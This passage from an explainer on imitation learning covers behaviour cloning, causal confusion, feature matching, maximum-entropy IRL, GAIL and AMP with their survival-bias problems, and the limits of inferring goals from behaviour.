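| Kitchen chores | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Fit the tool | 80% | 78% | 76% |

The small drops suggest that the policies hadn't learned separate alternatives. Pan and colleagues think this is because demonstrations cover so few of the possible observations that two demonstrators rarely do different things in nearly the same situation. If people who pass the tree on the left usually approach from slightly further left, the policy can learn to go left from there and right from elsewhere, so training by squared error doesn't average the two directions. In the kitchen, policies trained by squared error did the chores in about as many different orders as flow policies.

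Another test by Pan and colleagues gave a less clear result. They replaced the human demonstrations with runs of a policy that has no randomness, so the same observation always led to the same action. Flow's lead over squared error fell from 20 percentage points (78% against 58%) to 8 (72% against 64%). They stress that a lead remained, but more than half of it disappeared, so variation between human demonstrations may explain a good part of flow's advantage on hard tasks. They also agree that when the data contain two different actions for the same observation, a policy trained with squared error produces an action between the two.

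One policy is trained with squared error but predicts each action twice, first making a guess and then refining it. During training, the refining step starts from a slightly noisy copy of the demonstrated action. On the hardest set of tasks in LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark, this policy succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a flow policy and 78.0% for an ordinary squared-error policy. In wider tests, neither the noise nor the second prediction was enough on its own.

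All three kinds of policy predicted held-out actions equally well, but Pan and colleagues found that they differed in unfamiliar situations, where flow and the two-step policy still produced plausible actions. That would help a robot recover after a slip, so the advantage may have more to do with compounding error than with trees. Simchowitz is an author of both papers, so this agreement with the earlier theory is not independent confirmation.

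### Braking because the brake light is on

An accurate policy may also rely on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the recorded actions well but reverses cause and effect. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

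Suppose a recording has 200 frames and the driver brakes for 20 of them in a row. A rule that repeats the previous frame's action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so its error rate is 1%. But if a car using this rule starts out not braking, it will never brake.

The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the observations. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with and without this information predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. When the policies were in control, however, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower prediction error but also a lower score.

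De Haan and colleagues also cite results from a realistic driving game, where nobody had added a misleading cue. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. But collision counts varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6 respectively.

One remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. Researchers train one network to act with any subset of the inputs switched off, then either run it with different subsets and compare the total rewards, or ask the demonstrator about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. In two simple control tasks, comparing rewards identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. Adversarial imitation also solved one of these tasks, but needed about 1,500 episodes. DAgger can also correct an agent that relies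 on the wrong inputs, such as its own previous action, because that action stops being a good guide once the agent makes mistakes. However, DAgger needed far more answers from the demonstrator.

The remedy needs either a reward or a demonstrator who answers questions, and asking questions didn't work on the Atari games. It also needs each input to represent one separate thing. Performance fell when de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs together.

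Later methods relax some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs only recordings, but it addresses only policies that copy their own previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state to find out which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input the demonstrator used. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the policy's attention during training.

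Camera images make the search much harder. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) searches for the relevant image features inside a standard robot policy, and its method generalises better than the original policy. But its encoder turns each image into 153,600 numbers, far too many to test every subset. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robustness to irrelevant visual details as still unresolved, even in robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models.

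## Can the measure of likeness be learned from the demonstrations?

ADD learned how to weigh a character's errors, but it still compared the character with one recording, moment by moment. A more ambitious approach learns from the demonstrations what distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour, without aligning the agent with any recording. Early methods compared a short list of hand-picked quantities, and later ones replaced the list with a neural network.

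### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator's unknown reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are quantities the designer lists in advance. For the tea robot, one feature might be 1 on a wet square and 0 elsewhere, and another might be 1 on a square next to the stove. The designer supplies the list φ but not the weights *w*, so the reward in state *s* is *w* · φ(*s*). A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of the features it collects on average:

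$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\right]$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,w\cdot\phi(s_t)\right]=w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal returns, whatever the weights are. Suppose the person's trips and the robot's trips both average no wet squares and two squares next to the stove. Without discounting, both returns are twice the stove's weight, whether that weight is positive because the person enjoys the warmth or negative because the person is afraid of getting burned.

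The guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in the listed features. Suppose the only feature is a car's speed, and the demonstrator always drives at 50 km/h. A car that drives at 30 km/h on half its trips and 70 km/h on the other half has the same average speed. It earns the same return under any reward proportional to speed, but not under one that penalizes driving faster than 60 km/h. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss stays in proportion to how far the true reward departs from a weighted sum of the features.

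Their algorithm finds a matching policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to separate the demonstrator's feature expectations from those of the agent's policies. So a classifier was already producing the reward in 2004. When the algorithm stops, a person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the agent can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations close to the demonstrator's.

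Abbeel and Ng tried this in a simulated motorway game with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The table gives the share of time spent in collision and the weight the algorithm put on collisions.

| Style | Driver | Learned policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
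| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.23 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.11 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.01 |

The method copied reckless driving as readily as careful driving. It also needed far less data than the theory requires. With 15 features and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof needs about 19,000 recorded runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that the loss is below a tenth of the largest possible return.

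### Choosing among the policies that match

Many different policies can have the same feature expectations, and many different weights can explain the same behaviour. If all the weights are zero, for example, every policy is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity by choosing the probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrator's feature counts and is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

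$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where *f*<sub>ζ</sub> holds the feature counts of path ζ, θ holds the weights, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path *e* (about 2.7) times as likely.

Suppose the tea robot has three possible routes: above the puddle, below it and through it. The person went above it on nine trips out of ten and through it once. If the only feature is whether the route is wet, the best-fitting weight is −1.5. The model then gives the wet route a probability of 10% and each dry route 45%. The two dry routes get the same probability, even though the person never went below the puddle, because the feature doesn't distinguish between them.

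Fitting the weights is a matter of comparing counts. To make the demonstrations more likely, each weight moves in the direction of

$$\tilde f-\mathbb{E}_{P}[f_\zeta]$$

which is the demonstrator's average count minus the model's. If the model steps in the puddle more often than the person did, the weight on wet squares falls. The adjustment stops when the counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal return still applies.

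Spreading probability over whole paths gives different results from spreading it over the choices at each junction. Suppose three equally good roads lead to a town, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that splits probability equally at each junction gives the separate road 50% and the other two 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues' model, which spreads probability over whole paths, gives each road a third.

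They tested it on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips it hadn't trained on, the model's most likely route covered an average of 79% of the distance the driver took. The fastest route covered 72%, and the route predicted by the best competing model of driver preferences covered 78%. The gain over the competing model was statistically significant but small.

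The method suits a road map because a computer can calculate the expected counts for the whole network. It can't easily do this for a simulated body with dozens of joints. If actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues also need an approximation, which assumes that chance has little effect on people's choices.

### Replacing the list with a classifier

Ho and Ermon let the reward be any function of state and action instead of a weighted sum of listed features. They proved that training an agent on the inferred reward then gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The reward for each pair of state and action is adjusted until the agent visits that pair as often as the demonstrator does.

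An exact match isn't useful with a limited number of recordings, though. Most possible pairs never appear in them, so the agent would have to avoid those pairs altogether. A neural network that classifies pairs can generalise to similar ones, and *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) uses such a network as its discriminator. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the agent's current policy and record its pairs of state and action.
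2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output *D* moves towards 1 on the demonstrator's pairs and towards 0 on the agent's.
3. Give the agent a reward of −log(1 − *D*) for each of its pairs.
4. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, then return to step 1.

(Ho and Ermon label the pairs the other way round, which makes no difference to the result.) Apart from an optional bonus for acting randomly, the whole procedure solves

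$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

where ρ<sub>E</sub> is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and ρ<sub>π</sub> is the agent's. For a fixed agent, the best discriminator outputs ρ<sub>E</sub>/(ρ<sub>E</sub> + ρ<sub>π</sub>). Putting this back into the formula gives, up to a constant, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$$

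This adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each measure from their average, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

As an example, sort everything the tea robot does into dry and wet steps, and suppose the person takes only dry ones.

| Robot's wet steps | *D* for a dry step | Reward for a dry step | Reward for a wet step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0 |
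| None | 0.50 | 0.69 | never occurs |

The discriminator compares the demonstrator's behavior with the robot's current behavior, so the reward for the same dry step falls as the robot improves. An agent's reward during training is therefore a poor guide to how well it is performing.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. With a four-legged body, matching a fixed list of features produced policies that did worse than acting at random. Behaviour cloning was better than GAIL at a simple reaching task.

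The comparison with behaviour cloning is weakened by the recordings, which contained only scattered moments from each run and so made the task harder. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets complete runs. They also report that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 demonstrated steps, but may take 25 million practice steps of its own.

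### Matching a style instead of a recording

A discriminator doesn't need to know which recording the agent is copying, or how far through it the agent should be. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, use this to give simulated characters a style of movement. Their discriminator, the "adversarial motion prior", receives two consecutive frames of motion and is trained to output 1 for frames from the recordings and −1 for the character's. The character's style reward is

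$$r=\max\left[0,\ 1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\right]$$

This version minimises a different measure, the Pearson χ² divergence, which Peng, Ma and colleagues chose because it had made training more stable in earlier work on generating images. Half of the total reward comes from style and half from a task, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed.

The character can then choose whatever recorded movement suits the task. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, it walked when the target speed was about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5. Its average task score was 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.46 with only walking clips and 0.63 with only running clips. In another test, it walked up to a target and punched it, although no clip showed both actions.

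This freedom comes from ignoring the order of longer sequences, as optimal transport over pairs of frames also does. If an actor bows and then waves, a character that waves and then bows produces nearly all the same pairs, so the discriminator can hardly tell the two apart. The order matters for a dance or a greeting, but not for a walking style.

Another problem is *mode collapse*, in which the character imitates only a few of the clips. Peng, Ma and colleagues report that this tends to happen when the set of clips is large and varied, even though the reward formula doesn't favour it. Suppose half the clips show walking and half show running, and the character only walks. The best discriminator for this reward outputs −1/3 for walking, which earns 0.56, while good running would earn 1. But the character has to learn to run by trial and error, and a clumsy mixture of the two gaits resembles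 neither and may earn almost nothing, which may be one reason the character keeps walking.

The method and DeepMimic were each trained on single clips for comparison. Dynamic time warping then removed differences in timing before the average position error was measured.

| Motion | DeepMimic | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Spin | 6.3 cm | 4.7 cm |
| Sideflip | 19.1 cm | 12.4 cm |
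| Backflip | 7.6 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Front flip | 27.8 cm | 42.5 cm |

DeepMimic had the lower error on 18 of the 20 motions tested, although AMP was often close. On the front flip, the AMP character shuffled forwards and never left the ground. A tracking method can prevent this by ending the episode when the pose is too far from the recording, but AMP has no matching frame to measure the pose against.

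### Paid to stay, paid to leave

Shuffling is also a good strategy for much the same reason as the DeepMimic character's backward hop. AMP's reward is never negative and the episode ends if the character falls, so attempting the flip risks losing all the reward left in the episode.

The same bias affects GAIL. Its formula gives a reward of about 0.1 for a step that the discriminator considers only 10% likely to be the demonstrator's, and about 0.7 for a step it considers equally likely to be the demonstrator's or the robot's. A robot that wanders round the kitchen for 100 steps at 0.1 each therefore gets 10 points, while one that delivers the tea in 10 steps at 0.7 each gets only 7.

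Kostrikov and colleagues show that this *survival bias* can make an agent depart from perfect imitation. In a simplified version of their example, the person carries the tea from the counter to the doorway and from there to the table, where the episode ends. The robot has learned to do the same, so both steps get a reward of 0.69. Stepping back from the doorway to the counter gets a reward of 0, because the person never did it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes have the following returns.

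| Route | Return |
|---|---|
| Counter, doorway, table | 1.38 |
| Counter, doorway, counter, doorway, table | 2.05 |

The detour yields more reward because the robot can repeat the first step. The direct route would yield more only if the reward for that step were less than 2% of the reward for the last step.

A reward of log *D* has the opposite problem, since it is always negative. Ten steps indistinguishable from the person's total about −7, while a single obviously wrong step that ends the episode scores −2.3, so the agent learns to finish early. A third formula, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), can be positive or negative. But early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's steps, so most rewards are negative and the agent again learns to finish early.

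None of this contradicts Ho and Ermon's proof, in which every episode is endless. In practice, episodes end and the agent receives zero reward afterwards. That is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one, so it isn't neutral.

To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues add a "finished" state to the recordings and to the agent's runs, and let the discriminator score it like any other state. The agent keeps receiving that score after the episode ends. In the tea example, being finished also earns 0.69 per step, so the direct route earns 69.3 in total. The detour earns 68.6 because one of its steps earns nothing.

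They tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. Given 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely with the always-positive reward but learned quickly with the fix.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on some earlier successes. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the hopper received a reward of 0.69 for each step it stayed up. It had no access to demonstrations, but it still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than behaviour cloning. On tasks where most of the score comes from not falling over, a good result may be weak evidence of what the discriminator learned.

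### The formula between the classifier and the reward

The same discriminator can therefore train very different agents, depending on how its output is converted into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare four existing conversion formulas with one they found by automated search. In the table, *x* stands for log(*D*/(1 − *D*)), which is positive where the demonstrator visits a pair more often than the agent does.

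| Method | Reward | *D* = 0.1 | *D* = 0.5 | *D* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − *D*) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| GAIL-heuristic | log *D* | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| AIRL | *x* | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| FAIRL | −*x*e<sup>*x*</sup> | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 |
| DAIL | ½*D*(tanh *x* + 1) | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

Counterintuitively, FAIRL penalizes the agent for doing things that the demonstrator does more often than the agent does. It gives the highest rewards to state-action pairs that the agent visits somewhat more often than the demonstrator does, which is supposed to make the agent gradually expand its range of behaviour and cover the demonstrator's from the outside in. FAIRL did badly in all of Chirra and colleagues' comparisons, probably because its penalties have no limit.

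DAIL, short for "discovered adversarial imitation learning", came from a search in which a language model combined existing formulas into new ones. Chirra and colleagues trained an agent with each of 200 candidates on a simplified Space Invaders game. They kept the formulas whose agents behaved most like the demonstrator as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on optimal transport, so the search still relied on a distance that people had chosen. On that game, DAIL's runs were 20% closer than GAIL's to the demonstrator's, and its score was 12.5% higher.

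DAIL also beat the other formulas on two games it hadn't been developed on. It had the best average score on five simulated bodies, although its median was slightly below AIRL's.

The difference in AIRL's results between the two groups fits the account of survival bias. Every episode with the simulated bodies lasted 1,000 steps, so an agent couldn't gain by finishing early or late, and AIRL did slightly better than GAIL. AIRL did poorly in the games, which could end early. Chirra and colleagues think its mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to lose on purpose.

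They attribute DAIL's success to its ignoring bad behaviour. GAIL gives a noticeable reward even for nearly random actions, while DAIL gives almost none until the agent's behaviour begins to resemble the demonstrator's. This also weakens the survival bias. Under DAIL, a hundred steps at *D* = 0.1 earn 0.12 in total and ten steps at *D* = 0.5 earn 2.5, so the robot that delivers the tea now earns more than the one that wanders. But DAIL's rewards are never negative, so in the doorway example, where the repeated step looks exactly like the person's, the detour still earns more.

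DAIL doesn't correspond to any of the standard divergences, so there is no proof that the agent will match the demonstrator. It isn't reliably better than GAIL either. Chirra and colleagues repeated the comparison on the three games with different restrictions on the discriminator, scoring random play as 0 and the demonstrator's level as 1.

| Restriction on the discriminator | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
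| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Keep the network's weights small | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Bonus for uncertain outputs | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Limit each layer's sensitivity to its input | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Penalize steep slopes | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL's average ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 depending on the restriction, a wider spread than the gap between the two formulas in any row. A published improvement in the formula could easily depend on a setting that seems like a technical detail.

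### Chasing a moving classifier

Adversarial training can also oscillate. Suppose people pass the puddle above and below equally often, and the robot always goes above. A discriminator trained on the robot's latest runs learns to classify going below as human. The robot then switches to going below, the discriminator learns the opposite, and the robot switches back.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm avoids this because the demonstrator has to beat every policy found so far. Peng, Ma and colleagues store the character's past runs for a similar reason, and train the discriminator on samples from them. Kostrikov and colleagues do this too, and their method needed about a tenth as much practice as GAIL on average, partly because it also reuses old runs to train the policy. The discriminator then compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all the agent's past policies instead of the current one. Kostrikov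 and colleagues left out the correction for this, and training still worked well.

The slope penalty was the most important part of AMP's training method. Without it, performance swung widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws. The discriminator's inputs also matter. When Peng, Ma and colleagues removed joint speeds from them, a character meant to roll sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground instead.

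More recent methods still use learned scores, but some combine them with other signals. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, train a flow model on demonstrations and use it both to score the agent's behaviour and to suggest an action in each state the agent reaches. The score encourages exploration but can be wrong in states far from any demonstration, while the suggested actions keep the agent closer to familiar behaviour. In their tests, the two signals together worked better than either alone.

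### A goal or a test of resemblance?

A reward function normally describes what an agent should achieve, so another agent could use it to learn the same task. A GAIL discriminator stops serving this purpose as training succeeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that once the agent matches the demonstrator, the discriminator outputs 0.5 in all cases. Every step by the agent or the demonstrator then earns a reward of 0.69. A new robot trained on that final discriminator would be in the same position as the hopper and would learn mainly to keep the episode going.

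Abbeel and Ng's weights look more like a goal, since the weight on collisions is negative when the driver avoids other cars and positive when the driver aims for them. But their guarantee depends only on matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, so it holds even if the weights differ from the demonstrator's own.

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano interprets their method as imitation. In his account, step 2 of the algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the human from every policy found so far, and step 4 looks for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the human. He considers both "classifier" and "reward function" reasonable names for what step 2 learns. But he argues that the method can never outperform the demonstrator and will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration.

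Christiano's argument holds for the mixture of policies that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. It is less clear whether it holds for the individual policies, each of which is optimal for some guess at the weights. Abbeel and Ng let the designer choose among these by inspection, and one of them could be better than the demonstrator. In the driving game, for example, the policy they picked for the style "hit as many cars as possible" spent more time in collision than the driver had.

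Copying the demonstrator's quirks is harder to avoid, because the policy has to match every feature count, including those the demonstrator didn't care about. The driver in the middle lane was ignoring the other cars, not trying to hit them, but still spent 6% of the time in collision. A policy with the same feature expectations has to do so too.

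## Can the demonstrator's goal be inferred from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive because an agent that knew what the driver in the middle lane wanted could pursue that goal without copying the collisions. In their version of the problem, Ng and Russell assume that the observed behaviour is optimal, so a reward counts as a solution if, in every state, the person's action has an expected return at least as high as any other action's.

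Any behaviour is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, and many other rewards can also explain the same demonstrations. How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an engineer who only wants a robot to imitate someone doesn't need the person's true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help the robot to imitate. Finding out what the person values does require the true preferences.

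### Different rewards, the same behaviour

*Potential-based shaping* changes a reward without changing the best policy. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the doorway has a potential of 10, every other square has 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Stepping into the doorway now earns an extra 9. Stepping out again costs 10, but this happens one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the two changes cancel. Over an endless run, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

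$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total reward of every run from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of those runs stays the same. An observer can't distinguish someone who only wants tea from someone who also likes entering doorways and dislikes leaving them.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that only three kinds of change to a reward function, alone or combined, preserve the ranking of all policies. These are shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. All three are harmless as long as the robot has the same environment and discount factor as the person.

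Optimal behaviour leaves a more serious ambiguity, because it reveals only the person's first choice. Someone who always walks round the puddle prefers that to wading. If a chair blocks the dry route, the robot can't infer from this whether the person would rather wade or go without tea.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, provided the mistakes follow a known pattern. The usual assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*:

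$$P(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a)}$$

Here *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how consistently the person picks better actions. (Maximum-entropy IRL makes a similar assumption about whole paths.) Under this model, small mistakes are more common than big ones, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse it is than the best action. If people behaved this way, enough observation would reveal how they rank every policy in that environment.

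### Watching the person somewhere else

Observing the person in several environments narrows the possibilities further. Moving the puddle to the upper side of the kitchen, for example, would show whether the person dislikes water or just likes that side. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports that Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the robot sees optimal behaviour under every way the environment could work. Only the reward's scale and an added constant then remain unknown, and neither affects which behaviour is best.

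A reward inferred from behaviour in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a slippery floor. A person who steps right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. The following two rewards, adapted from the paper's example, depend only on how the person moves.

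| Movement | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average and trying to go left earns −1 under both rewards, so no behaviour there can distinguish the two rewards. On a dry floor, where every step goes in the intended direction, a robot maximising Reward 1 goes right and one maximising Reward 2 goes left.

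### Bad at getting tea, or good at getting coffee?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person's goals lead to actions. If the observer has to infer this as well, it cannot be sure even whether the person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it.

Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality, the chance of choosing tea is 1/(1 + e<sup>−βΔ</sup>), where Δ is the value of tea minus the value of coffee. Only the product of β and Δ affects the choices.

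| Value of tea minus coffee (Δ) | β | Chance of choosing tea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

The top two rows differ only in the units of value, so a robot could use either. In the bottom row, the person prefers coffee but tends to choose the drink they like less. Observing the person for longer would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is right. Observing them in new environments wouldn't show this either, because reversing both the goal and the way of choosing leaves behaviour the same everywhere.

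Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this by describing a person in terms of a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The robot observes only the policy. Even perfect information about the policy can't rule out any reward, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Here are four explanations of someone who always carries tea round the puddle.

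| What the person wants | How the person plans | What a robot with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tea and dry feet | Well | Carry the tea round the puddle |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | Takes the largest immediate reward | Repeat the person's walk |
| No tea and wet feet | Picks the worst plan | Stand in the puddle without the tea |

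Armstrong and Mindermann build on an earlier theorem to conclude that every policy the robot could adopt is risky, because for each one, some reward that fits the observations makes the robot's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations of a demonstrator's behaviour doesn't work as a way to infer their goal, even though scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

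Any explanation must be able to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The "fixed routine" and "exactly what they do" explanations add only a few lines to that program, so they are close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible explanation to be longer, because it must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes. The reversed explanation is about as long as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. In a short talk, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available.

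They conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's goals or planning that observation alone can't supply. One is that β is positive, which rules out the coffee lover who keeps choosing tea.

The claim that a sensible explanation must be longer is the weakest part of the argument. A fixed routine has to cover what the person would do in every possible situation. The shortest way to write that down might be to list a few goals and habits of thought and have a program work out the behaviour from them. The sensible explanation would then be the shortest, and the routine built from it would be slightly longer.

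The argument may also prove too much. Someone could similarly explain the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a single law of nature that lists everything that happened afterwards, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But a robot that will pursue the person's goals has to separate them correctly from the person's mistakes, while a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any division between laws and starting conditions that gives the right predictions.

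The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, even though a small difference in length can make it much less likely. If the minus signs add ten bits and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the reversed one is about a thousand times less likely. However, the choice of programming language can change program lengths by more than ten bits, and the person's behaviour doesn't determine which language to use.

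Behaviour alone certainly fits any reward, but the argument that simplicity can't identify the right one is informal. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results "semi-formal". In practice, rather than relying on simplicity alone, IRL methods assume a model of how people choose, which raises the problem of what happens when that model is wrong.

### The closed café

The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of behaviour that could mislead a robot about a person's goal. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the robot assumes that people know everything relevant, it will infer that the person wanted a walk. Someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work, perhaps because they believe in it, picked up the wrong pill or want its side effects. Someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and the robot infers that they enjoy resetting them.

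In a worked example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it lowers her utility by 1, and the robot has to infer how much she values finishing. Submitting early is slightly better, so a rational person would write it on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of her.

The standard model assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise. After she has put off writing the paper for six days, the model assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally writes it, the estimate of its value to her returns to roughly where it started, because the model now explains all her behaviour as noise. The other model allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a bias that gives too much weight to costs and rewards close to the present. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring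 about the paper.

Testing how well a model predicts behaviour may not reveal that it has the demonstrator's goal wrong. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal but gets two days wrong scores 98%. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that the details of how someone works might reveal the goal, but warn that simpler models without the right mechanism have sometimes predicted better.

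### Harmless errors and harmful ones

Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors each common model of behaviour can tolerate. They check whether the inferred reward and the true one have the same best policies, and whether they rank all policies in the same order. In the *maximum causal entropy* model in the table, people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
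|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong size of the bonus |

The tea drinker example shows that a wrong β is harmless as long as it is positive, because it only changes the units of value. Assuming Boltzmann rationality also works for many people whose mistakes don't follow its formula. It fails for Alice because on most days her most likely action, waiting, isn't the best one for her goal.

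All of this assumes that the robot knows how the environment works and how the person discounts the future. If the robot is wrong about either, none of these models is guaranteed to produce the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to lead to a similar reward, however small the error, though they had presumed in 2022 that a slight error would.

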